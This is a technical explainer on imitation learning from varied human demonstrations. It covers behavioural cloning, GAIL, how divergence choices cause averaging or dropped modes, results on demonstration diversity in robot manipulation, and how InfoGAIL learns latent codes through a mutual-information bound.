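# Inferring hidden structure in human demonstrations for imitation learning

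## What is latent structure in demonstrations?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of somebody doing it. Showing a task is often easier than writing down a score for doing it well. In driving, for example, a usable score would have to balance safety against comfort and speed. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) used 80 recordings, each 100 frames long, of a person overtaking another car in a racing simulator. The driver sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right, but the files don't label which. Anyone who watches a few recordings can see that there are two ways of passing, but a learning program receives only camera images, a few readings from the car and the driver's control inputs.

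Researchers call this kind of division latent structure. It is latent because the data has no labels for it, and it is structure because it explains differences between recordings that would otherwise look like noise.

A state *s* is the situation at one moment, here the camera image together with readings such as the car's speed. An action *a* is how much the driver steers, accelerates and brakes in that state. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration, written $\tau$, is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by an expert, usually a person. After every action the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, uses the same set-up but adds a numerical reward for each step, which the imitator never sees.

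The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the values add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on an older result that policies and valid occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing a pair's value by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. If the only two options are "close behind a slow car, steer left", with the value 0.3, and "close behind a slow car, steer right", with 0.1, the policy steers left 75 per cent of the time in that state. Copying a policy therefore amounts to matching a table of frequencies. The table doesn't record which pairs came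 from the same drive, which matters a good deal when the drivers differ.

### Behavioural cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state, treating each recorded state-action pair as a separate prediction problem. Training maximises the sum of $\log \pi(a\mid s)$ over the recorded pairs, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. Behavioural cloning needs no simulator and no further contact with the expert.

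A policy trained to copy a competent driver can fail when it controls the car. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings hold almost no examples of recovering from the verge. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the driver's path, where the policy has seen less data and errs more, which takes it further off. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over *T* steps of its own driving, because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, we would expect one mistake if errors didn't compound, but the bound allows a mistake at every step.

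*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth with task length is partly an artefact of the training loss and its analysis. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, training on log-probabilities with one set of parameters for all time steps makes the growth linear. If the total reward also stays bounded as tasks get longer, the growth disappears.

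For continuous actions such as steering angles, Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with task length, even in control systems that look benign, though sufficiently spread-out expert data removes the problem. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), guarantees like those for discrete actions require a closeness to the expert that is not feasible to estimate when actions are continuous. These results concern what can happen, but in a test by Foster and colleagues on a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the cloned policy did no worse on longer tasks.

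### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, is the method of Ho and Ermon on which most of the latent-variable work builds. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator *D* scores whether a state-action pair came from the expert or from the learned policy, and the policy changes until the discriminator can no longer separate the two. The objective is

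$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the learned policy and of the expert, the sum runs over all state-action pairs, and $H(\pi)$ measures how unpredictable the learned policy's actions are. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much randomness the training encourages; Ho and Ermon left it at zero on all but one of their tasks. In this form *D* is close to 1 for pairs from the learner and close to 0 for pairs from the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey, use the opposite convention, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing formulas.

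A training round has three steps. First, the current policy runs in the environment and produces fresh trajectories. Second, the discriminator's weights take a small step that raises the objective, which pushes *D* up on the fresh pairs and down on the recorded ones. Third, the policy's weights take a step that lowers the objective, by reinforcement learning with $\log D(s,a)$ as the penalty for each action. These penalties add up over the rest of the trajectory, so an action that looks harmless in itself but leads to states that no expert visits is penalised heavily, a signal that behavioural cloning lacks.

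With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal (up to a constant) the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only when the two measures are identical, in which case *D* outputs one half everywhere.

This training requires a simulator, or some other environment where the learner can fail safely, because the first term of the objective averages over states that the learner reaches by its own actions, and the recordings do not contain them. The algorithm also treats the environment as a black box, so it cannot pass gradients through it and must estimate how to change the weights from the outcomes of many trials. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

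In return, GAIL needed few demonstrations. It mostly beat behavioural cloning across nine simulated control tasks, though cloning did better on a simple reaching task. On the hardest task, in which a humanoid body learned to move, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never passed 60 per cent of expert performance. However, the demonstrations for each task came from a single trained policy rather than from people, so the experiments contain no disagreement between demonstrators.

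### Entropy and mutual information

To ask how much a recording reveals about an unlabelled choice, one needs a unit. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable *c* that takes each value with probability $p(c)$,

$$H(c)=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

in bits. If drivers pass on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the entropy of the side is 1 bit. If 90 per cent pass on the left it falls to about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "left" is usually correct. If everyone passes on the left it is zero. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) The $H(\pi)$ in GAIL's objective is the same idea applied to actions: the uncertainty about the next action given the state, summed over a drive with the usual discount.

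Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(c;\tau)=H(c)-H(c\mid\tau)$$

In the even split, a complete recording shows which side the driver took, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. If the clip instead stops just as the car begins to drift, and whatever it shows makes one side 90 per cent likely, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the clip supplies about 0.53 bits. A clip that ends before the driver has given any sign supplies no information. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of *c*, so no method can recover more than 1 bit about a two-way choice.

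### How a recording comes about

Nearly all methods in this field share one model of how demonstrations are generated, which Li and colleagues formulate as a mixture of experts. For each demonstration, a code *c* is drawn from a distribution $p(c)$. The code selects a policy, which generates the whole trajectory by choosing each action in response to the current state. The imitator observes the trajectory but not the code. Li and colleagues assume $p(c)$ is known and have the algorithm learn how codes map to policies. They want a policy $\pi(a\mid s,c)$ that passes on the left or the right depending on how *c* is set. To learn it, they add a term to GAIL's objective that favours high mutual information between the code and the trajectory.

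*Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues, 2025) gives the same account without assuming how many policies there are. It separates two levels at which behaviour can vary: the single step, where several actions are reasonable in the same state, and the whole trajectory, where a choice at the start is correlated with a choice much later.

One of their test sets shows the difference. It holds 100 runs through a maze, half by the left-hand doors and half by the right-hand ones, and both routes meet at a door in the centre. A policy based only on the current position has no record at the central door of which side the run came from. At best it picks a side at random, so about half its runs switch sides, a route that appears in none of the recordings. Its state-action frequencies still match the recordings. Averaging the occupancy measures of the left-hand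 and right-hand runners gives a valid occupancy measure, and by the one-to-one result this policy is the only memoryless one that has it. A policy can therefore score perfectly on GAIL's objective (with $\lambda$ at zero) while taking routes that nobody took. This is a different problem from mode collapse, in which a learned policy reproduces only some of the modes, or distinct ways of behaving, in the demonstrations.

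The maze also shows a limit of the reassuring results on behavioural cloning. Foster and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is in the set of policies under consideration. When each person in a group keeps to their own side, no single rule mapping the current state to an action describes the group's behaviour. If the set contains only such rules, the assumption fails, however large the network.

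### Four sources of variation

The single letter *c* can stand for quite different things, and a method that suits one of them may be wrong for another.

The overtaking recordings vary in strategy or style. Passing on the left and passing on the right are both acceptable, and a good imitator should be able to do both. This variation is usually attributed to different people having different habits, but Li and colleagues point out that the same person may also decide differently when the same situation recurs. The code is therefore assigned to each recording rather than to each driver.

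Skill is different because it has a better end and a worse one. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, give each demonstrator *i* an unknown expertise level $\alpha_i$, the probability that any given state-action pair from that person came from the best policy. The demonstrator's data is then a blend,

$$\rho_i=\alpha_i\,\rho_{\text{best}}+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{\text{poor}}$$

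with the same two ingredients for everybody and only the proportions differing. Here nobody wants an imitator that reproduces the full range. The point of inferring the variation is to discard part of it, and an algorithm that mistook clumsiness for a style would faithfully learn to be clumsy.

Variation can also occur within a single demonstration, as the demonstrator moves from one subtask to the next. An overtaking driver approaches the car ahead, pulls out, passes and returns to the lane, and the right response to an open road differs between these phases. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a household robot system that divides recordings of chores such as setting a table into segments like "move", "open" and "grasp". One code per recording cannot represent these changes, so the model needs a sequence of codes and a way to specify when one ends and the next begins.

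The last source is hidden context, which is information that the demonstrator acted on but the imitator does not observe. The examples in Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis are the weather and the driver's mood. A driver may brake early because the road is wet, and would brake later if it were dry. If the recording omits the wet road, the early braking looks like a personal preference. Style and weather need different treatment because a user can choose a style but not the weather, and the weather also changes the effects of an action.

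Real datasets mix all of these. Petitbois and colleagues list differing objectives and skill levels among the sources of diversity in human data, along with hesitation and noisy actions, which may have no underlying structure. A variation is worth encoding if it is behaviour-relevant, meaning that knowing it changes the prediction of what the demonstrator does next. Formally, a variable *v* is relevant in state *s* if the action distribution $p(a\mid s,v)$ differs from $p(a\mid s)$. The colour of the other car varies between recordings and would be easy to identify from the images, but it is not relevant if drivers treat red and blue cars alike.

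The code's relevance also changes over time. Just before a driver pulls out, knowing the intended side provides up to one bit of information. Once the car has moved out to the left, the state already shows the side, so the code adds no information until the driver faces another choice of the same kind, as at the central door of the maze.

A demonstrator's name is an in-between case, since it helps predict actions only to the extent that the person behaves differently from the others. Pan and colleagues use these differences to estimate the quality of actions in recordings labeled by demonstrator but not by quality. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator a state-action pair came from, then use its predictions to infer the probability that the action was good. If every demonstrator had the same share of good actions, the names would give the method no signal.

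## What goes wrong when an imitator ignores the variation?

The easiest way to use recordings from several people is to pool them and fit one policy, as if a single expert had produced them all. This can fail in at least three ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Averaging

Suppose an obstacle stands in the road. Half the experts steer −1 (hard left) and half steer +1 (hard right). A policy that outputs a single steering value *a* and trains on squared error has the average loss

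$$L(a)=\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2=a^2+1$$

The loss is lowest at $a=0$, which steers straight into the obstacle. The loss there is 1, compared with 2 for either action the experts took. More recordings don't help, since they only make the estimate of the average more precise. If 60 per cent of the experts go right, the policy steers 0.2 to the right and probably still hits the obstacle.

Behavioural cloning averages the demonstrated actions in a common case, where the policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) of fixed width around a predicted action. Maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions is then the same as minimising squared error. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a racing driver who sometimes goes left and sometimes right around an obstacle. In this example, a cloned policy of this kind drives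 into the obstacle.

Recordings of people show signs of the same effect. The robomimic benchmark study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), normally used a policy that outputs a mixture of several Gaussians and can therefore put a peak on each option. Switching to a policy that outputs one action considerably reduced success on data from several operators, with a relative drop of 58 per cent on a task in which two robot arms hand over a hammer. Averaging is a likely explanation, though the switch also removed the policy's randomness.

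### Dropping modes

The experts' steering forms two equal peaks at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single Gaussian policy cannot fit both peaks, even if training adjusts its width as well as its centre. Which poor fit results depends on how training measures the mismatch.

Ke and colleagues treat several imitation methods as different choices of one kind of measure, the f-divergence. Let *p* be the expert's distribution over outcomes and *q* the learner's. For each outcome, the ratio $r=p/q$ is 1 if the two agree, and the divergence is the average of $f(r)$ over what the learner does:

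$$D_f=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(r)\big]$$

where *f* is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the choice of *f* sets the price of each kind of error.

With $f(u)=u\ln u$ we get the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages $\ln(p/q)$ over the expert's actions. Maximum likelihood minimises this, and so does behavioural cloning. With $f(u)=-\ln u$ we get the reverse KL divergence, which averages $\ln(q/p)$ over the learner's own actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, compares each distribution with a half-and-half blend of the two and averages the results. For the steering example the values, in nats, are roughly these:

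| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wide Gaussian centred on 0 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.40 |
| One narrow Gaussian on the right-hand peak | 99 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Maximum likelihood produces the wide Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 1. It minimizes forward KL, which heavily penalizes assigning almost no probability to any action the experts take, so the Gaussian has to cover both peaks. As a result, the policy's most likely action is to steer straight ahead. About 38 per cent of its actions fall within 0.5 of straight ahead, where the experts almost never steer.

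Under reverse KL, the narrow Gaussian has a much lower divergence. It takes only actions that experts take, but twice as often as they do, so its divergence is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats. Reverse KL adds no further penalty for the missing left-hand peak. In general, keeping a single mode that accounts for a share *w* of the demonstrations gives a divergence of $-\ln w$. Dropping a style that appears in 10 per cent of them adds only about 0.11 nats, so rare styles are the easiest to lose.

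The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the other two. It can never exceed $\ln 2$, which limits the penalty for missing a mode or taking an action that no expert takes. Here it favours the single peak, but in a small problem from Ke and colleagues it can favour randomising instead. There is one state with three actions, and the experts choose *a* and *b* equally often and never choose *c*. The learner can always choose *a*, always choose *b*, or randomise, taking *a* and *b* with probability $\epsilon$ each and *c* the rest of the time. Forward KL is infinite for either fixed choice, so it favours randomising however often that leads to *c*. Reverse KL is infinite for any policy that ever takes *c*, so it favours a fixed choice. Jensen–Shannon, which is GAIL's measure, favours randomising once $\epsilon$ exceeds $1/4$, so a policy that takes *c* just under half the time scores better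 than one that only takes actions the experts take.

Ke and colleagues searched every policy in this problem and in a nine-square grid with a bad square in the middle. The policies that scored best on forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence interpolated between the experts' options, while those that scored best on reverse KL kept to one option. Both are toy problems, though. In the larger tests, on simulated robots, the demonstrations had only one mode, and training needed some of the true reward to converge reliably.

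*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) correctly describes GAIL's divergence as more mode-seeking, meaning more likely to settle on one peak, than the forward KL that behavioural cloning minimises. This seems to contradict the point above, but the paper is only comparing GAIL with behavioural cloning.

Whether dropping a mode counts as a failure depends on what the imitator is for. Ke and colleagues argue that in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one of the experts' approaches. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also favours reverse KL, on the grounds that averaging can be dangerous, while a policy with less variety than the expert at least stays close to the demonstrations. This is persuasive for a car that only has to get past an obstacle, but much less so for a traffic simulator that needs both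 kinds of driver, or for a robot whose only learned route is blocked.

### Mixing

A more flexible policy solves both problems, at least in principle. Diffusion policies, for example, can put probability on several separate actions. If the policy can match the expert's distribution exactly, all of these divergences reach zero together, so the choice between them stops mattering. Mixing can still occur, because it results from what training compares, not from the choice of divergence.

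The maze runs that switched sides at the central door were a case of mixing. The effect is easy to calculate for a car that passes two obstacles in a row. One expert passes both on the left, another passes both on the right, and both return to the middle of the road between obstacles. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each obstacle matches every state-action frequency in the demonstrations, but half its runs pass the two obstacles on different sides, which neither expert does. With five obstacles, only one run in 16 follows either expert.

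Two experts who always switch sides would produce the same frequencies. No method that uses only this table can distinguish the two groups, however much data it has.

Comparing whole runs does reveal the difference. The forward KL divergence between the experts' runs and the policy's runs is $\ln 2$, or 1 bit, which is also the mutual information between an expert's first and second choices. The reverse KL divergence is infinite because the policy produces runs that no expert would. Ke and colleagues proved that the divergence between runs is at least as large as the divergence between average state-action distributions, but a small divergence between those distributions does not guarantee a small divergence between runs.

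A left-right run is odd but harmless for the car, but this kind of mixing would matter in other tasks. Suppose one cook salts the pasta water at the start and another at the end, and salted and unsalted water look the same. A policy that decides at random each time whether to add salt will salt the water twice in a quarter of its runs and not at all in another quarter.

Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained plain GAIL on the overtaking recordings. The car passed on the right and then, once ahead, swung suddenly to the left, instead of learning left-hand and right-hand passes separately. They attribute this to the discriminator, which receives one state-action pair at a time, so the policy only has to match most of the pairs. A car on the left with open road ahead looks like the end of a left-hand pass, however it got there, and the swing takes only a few frames. This explanation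 fits the theory well, but the evidence is a plot of sample trajectories, not a count of how often the swing occurred. Their policy was also a fixed-width Gaussian, which cannot put separate peaks on left and right in the same state, and this may have caused some of the problem.

### When does variety help?

Variation in the demonstrations can also help an imitator that ignores it. People who do a task differently pass through different states, so their recordings cover more of the situations a slightly wrong policy may reach. This gives the imitator some protection against compounding errors.

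The robomimic study gives an early measurement of the balance. For each task, Mandlekar and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and 300 from six operators, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The table shows success rates, in per cent, on Square, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to fit a square nut over a rod. It compares plain behavioural cloning with a recurrent policy, which keeps a memory of earlier observations.

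| Training data for Square | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Recurrent cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| The two experienced operators of the six | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| The same two plus the two inexperienced ones | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Adding 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced operators made plain cloning worse and recurrent cloning better. But the recurrent policy still did better with consistent data, scoring 84.0 per cent when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single expert and 73.3 per cent when trained on a mixed set of the same size.

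Memory is what a policy would need to avoid mixing, because earlier movements can reveal whose habits to follow. In line with this, the recurrent policy's lead on Square grew from about 5 points with one operator to about 25 with six. But on the hammer task it led by 54 points with only one operator, so memory must help for other reasons too. The operators also differed in skill, speed and strategy all at once, which makes it hard to say which difference did the damage. (The success rates are the best that each training run reached at any point, so they flatter every method somewhat.)

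Operators may follow the same path at different speeds, which gives a policy that predicts the next stretch of motion several incompatible targets for the same situation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, removed the speed differences from their data and kept the differences in path. Over four tasks, including pouring water and folding shorts, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as they gained from 2.5 times the pre-training data. With only 15 demonstrations of sandwich-making, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.52. For tasks like these, removing a difference can work better than modelling it. Shi and colleagues note that the method wouldn't suit table tennis, where speed is part of the skill. The comparison also doesn't show that variety of path is useful, because the data included different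 paths both before and after the speed differences were removed.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, varied the path directly. In simulation, a motion planner generated the demonstrations and sent the robot's hand through a waypoint on a circle above the target. A wider circle gives longer detours, and the angle of approach can be random or fixed. To measure the variety, they took the stretches in which the arm moves freely, reduced each to 50 points, and removed differences in the target's position and orientation and in the distance travelled. The covariance matrix of the resulting shapes has eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction. Geometric entropy is

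$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of directions, is the exponential of the entropy (in nats) of the shares $\lambda_j/\sum_k\lambda_k$. On a cube-stacking task $H_G$ rose from 2.90 with no detour to 3.67 with the widest circle and random angles. With the same circle and one fixed angle it was only 3.00.

When Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion policy from scratch on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, success tended to rise with $H_G$ and then fall, and it peaked at lower variety as the dataset grew. With $\pi_{0.5}$, a Physical Intelligence model pretrained on a large body of robot data, success on cube-stacking fell fairly steadily as variety increased. Three people then recorded 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety for a real robot arm. Cube-stacking worked best at an $H_G$ of about 3.3, but more variety only worsened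 performance at placing a toy in a basket and opening a drawer.

Their explanation is that variety broadens coverage but also makes the right action more ambiguous, and a learner that already does well gains little from the coverage. This seems plausible, though five levels per task are few points for judging the shape of a curve. The measure is also limited because $H_G$ depends only on the covariance, so two tight clusters of paths and one continuous spread can have the same value. This difference matters in the steering example, where the wide Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the experts' two peaks but sends the car into the obstacle.

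Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DISCODEMO*, found a large benefit from variety in demonstrations generated by reinforcement learning rather than by people. Their generator draws a random code at the start of each episode and holds it fixed. It earns extra reward when different codes lead to different movements, but only if the attempt succeeds. They produced 3,000 successful demonstrations for each of four tasks and used them to fine-tune $\pi_{0.5}$. Average success was 62 per cent in simulation and 78 per cent on a real robot, against 40 and 39 per cent for the strongest alternative, where the data came from the same generator with the diversity reward switched off. This makes the comparison a fairly clean test of variety itself. The real-robot figures rest on 20 trials per task and a single training run for each data source.

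Here too, increasing diversity helped only up to a point. When Park and colleagues weighted it more heavily than that, the extra variety made task completion less reliable, and the imitator's average success fell. The gains seem to come at least partly from coverage. Adding corrective data, such as the generator's own actions in states the imitator had reached, improved success further, and it also helped the low-variety version.

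The two 2026 studies disagree on whether extra variety helps. Both fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to stack cubes, but extra variety hurt performance in Luo and colleagues' study and roughly doubled success in Park and colleagues', from 29 to 57 per cent in simulation. The kind of variety may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues imposed detours on a planner, whereas Park and colleagues started from a reinforcement learner that had settled on a very narrow solution, so they had more to gain from adding variety. The datasets also differed in size and in how they represented the robot's actions, so this explanation is only a guess.

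Neither study gives the imitator information about which variant each demonstration shows. Park and colleagues had this information because their generator used a known code for every demonstration, but they trained the imitator without it. Training on the same recordings with and without the codes would show how much of the performance loss from variety comes from not modelling it.

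## How does InfoGAIL learn hidden modes without labels?

InfoGAIL, Li and colleagues' method, extends GAIL by giving the policy an extra input, the latent code *c*, and an extra reward when its behaviour reveals which code it received. For the overtaking recordings, the code has two possible values, and the algorithm picks one at random before each drive. The values have no meaning at first, and training has to associate one with passing on the left and the other with passing on the right.

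### Why a policy can ignore its code

The extra input achieves little by itself. Suppose we train $\pi(a\mid s,c)$ with plain GAIL. The discriminator receives state-action pairs from all the drives together, so it compares the expert's occupancy measure with the average

$$\bar\rho(s,a)=\sum_c p(c)\,\rho_c(s,a)$$

where $\rho_c$ is the policy's occupancy measure when the code has the value *c*. Two policies with the same average match the expert equally well, however they divide the behaviour among the codes, and one option is not to divide it at all. As in the maze, an average of valid occupancy measures is itself valid, so some policy that ignores the code produces $\bar\rho$ exactly.

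The entropy bonus in GAIL's objective even favours ignoring the code. Ho and Ermon prove that entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so an average of two different measures has higher entropy than the average of their entropies. A policy that picks a side at random each time it overtakes therefore gets a larger bonus than one whose code determines the side in advance.

Li and colleagues' driving policy had a fixed-width Gaussian output, so it could benefit from the code, which could move its single peak left or right. But plain GAIL doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution. The policy that passed on the right and then swung to the left was their GAIL baseline, which also received a code.

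Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) had faced the same problem with images in *InfoGAN*. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator that turns random numbers into images against a discriminator that tries to distinguish those images from real ones. Chen and colleagues set aside a few of the random numbers as a code and rewarded the generator for high mutual information between the code and the image. They tested this on handwritten digits, using a code with ten equally likely values. The mutual information quickly reached 2.30 nats, or $\ln 10$, the maximum for such a code. An ordinary GAN with the same inputs made little use of the code. In a version with two additional continuous codes, the ten values mostly corresponded to the ten digits. After training without labels, matching each value to a digit gave a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate.

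### A lower bound on the information

InfoGAIL applies the same idea to drives. It tries to increase the mutual information $I(c;\tau)=H(c)-H(c\mid\tau)$, where $\tau$ is now a trajectory that the policy produces. The algorithm draws codes from a fixed distribution, so $H(c)$ is constant. $H(c\mid\tau)$ depends on the posterior $P(c\mid\tau)$, the probability that the policy was running with code *c*, given the drive it produced.

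Li and colleagues estimate the posterior with an inference network, $Q(c\mid\tau)$. With only a few codes, the posterior for a whole drive could instead be calculated from Bayes' rule, because the environment's transition probabilities are the same under every code and cancel out. But this requires running the policy on every frame under every code, and it does not give the posterior for a single state-action pair, which InfoGAIL uses in practice.

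An imperfect estimate is good enough because it can only understate the information. For any trajectory, the KL divergence from the true posterior to the estimate cannot be negative:

$$\sum_c P(c\mid\tau)\,\log\frac{P(c\mid\tau)}{Q(c\mid\tau)}\;\ge\;0$$

Moving the part with *Q* to the other side gives

$$\sum_c P(c\mid\tau)\log P(c\mid\tau)\;\ge\;\sum_c P(c\mid\tau)\log Q(c\mid\tau)$$

Averaged over trajectories, the left-hand side is $-H(c\mid\tau)$. Adding $H(c)$ to both sides gives the bound:

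$$L(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c)\;\le\;I(c;\tau)$$

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the true posterior and *Q*, so it is zero when *Q* is exact. The expectation is over pairs of a code and a trajectory. We can sample these pairs without the true posterior by drawing a code first and then running the policy with it. This gives the same joint distribution as drawing a trajectory first and then sampling its code from the true posterior. The correct code is therefore known for every trajectory used to train *Q*.

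Barber and Agakov derived the bound in 2003, before either method existed, in *The IM Algorithm*. They considered messages sent over a noisy channel, where an encoder turns the message into a signal and a decoder recovers it. They improve the encoder and decoder in turn, and show that raising the bound also raises a lower bound on the probability of recovering the message correctly. In InfoGAIL, the code is the message, the policy is the encoder, the drive is the signal and *Q* is the decoder.

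Take two equally likely codes, so that $H(c)=\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. Suppose *Q* gives the true code a probability of 0.9 in 90 per cent of cases and 0.1 in the rest. This *Q* is calibrated, since it is right as often as its probabilities imply. Then

$$L=0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1+\ln 2\approx-0.325+0.693\approx0.37\text{ nats}$$

which is 0.53 of the 1 bit available. The drives may hold more information than this. Perhaps the side of passing is obvious in every drive and *Q* has not yet learned to read it, because calibration doesn't make the bound tight.

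Overconfidence lowers the bound. If *Q* picks the right code just as often but always with a probability of 0.99, the bound falls to 0.22 nats, because the log-probability of the right code is $\ln 0.01\approx-4.6$ whenever *Q* is wrong. A *Q* that always gives each code a probability of one half yields a bound of zero, and one that is confident but no better than chance yields a negative bound, which is valid but uninformative.

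### The objective and one round of training

Adding the bound to GAIL's objective gives

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]-\lambda_1L(\pi,Q)-\lambda_2H(\pi)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}$ are discounted averages over the policy's drives and the expert's. The policy and *Q* both try to raise *L*, so they cooperate, while the policy and the discriminator compete as before. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much the policy gains by making its code recognisable.

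In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of codes from $p(c)$. The policy drives once with each code, which stays fixed for the whole drive. The algorithm then samples state-action pairs from these drives and an equal number from the recordings.

The discriminator takes the same step as in GAIL. *Q* then takes a step that raises $\log Q(c\mid s,a)$ on the policy's state-action pairs. This step is ordinary classification, with the code drawn at the start of the drive as the label.

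The policy moves last, using the updated discriminator and the updated *Q*. Leaving aside the entropy term, its reward for one action is

$$r(s,a,c)=-\log D(s,a)+\lambda_1\log Q(c\mid s,a)$$

As in GAIL, the simulator is a black box, so Li and colleagues update the policy with trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can change in one step. Because this method counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, it can reinforce an action that leads to a state in which the code is easier to recognise.

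The separation can grow from a chance difference early in training. Suppose the car passes on the left in 55 per cent of drives under code 1 and in 45 per cent under code 2. *Q* soon learns to assign code 1 a probability of 0.55 after a left-hand pass. Under code 1, with $\lambda_1=1$, the reward from *Q* is then $\ln 0.55\approx-0.60$ for passing on the left and $\ln 0.45\approx-0.80$ for passing on the right. This advantage of 0.20 makes left-hand passes more common under code 1, which in turn raises the probability that *Q* assigns to code 1 after a left-hand pass. When the split reaches 90 to 10, the advantage is about 2.2.

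Meanwhile, the discriminator keeps the overall mix of behaviour across the codes close to the demonstrations. If the people in the recordings pass on each side equally often, code 2 has to produce more right-hand passes as code 1 produces fewer. If both codes drifted to the left, the discriminator would learn to penalise left-hand passes.

The weight $\lambda_1$ needs little tuning, at least for images. Chen and colleagues found that a value of 1 was sufficient for discrete codes, though they typically used smaller values when some codes were continuous.

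### What the recordings contribute

Each round uses the recordings only to update the discriminator, which does not receive the code as input. The discriminator can penalise a policy that passes on the left too rarely overall, but without the code it cannot test whether the drives under code 1 resemble any particular group of recordings.

*Q* trains only on the policy's own drives because only those have a known code. Chen and colleagues compare InfoGAN with the older wake-sleep algorithm, in which a generator learns from real data in the "wake" phase and a recognition network learns from the generator's samples in the "sleep" phase. They call InfoGAN a "sleep-sleep" algorithm because it trains both networks on generated samples when it raises the bound. InfoGAIL trains *Q* the same way, so using it to label a human recording means extrapolating from the policy's driving to the person's.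 The labels become less reliable as the two differ more.

Like GAIL, InfoGAIL doesn't use information about which frames belong to the same recording. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. They could shuffle the expert's state-action pairs before training because neither the discriminator nor *Q* takes a sequence as input. InfoGAIL does assume that one code governs a whole drive, but this assumption affects only the drives the policy produces.

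Together, these facts do not determine what a code will represent. A discriminator that took the code as an input could determine this, but it would require a known code for each demonstration. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a later method, Triple-GAIL, that works this way and requires a strategy label for every demonstration.

### Practical choices and their price

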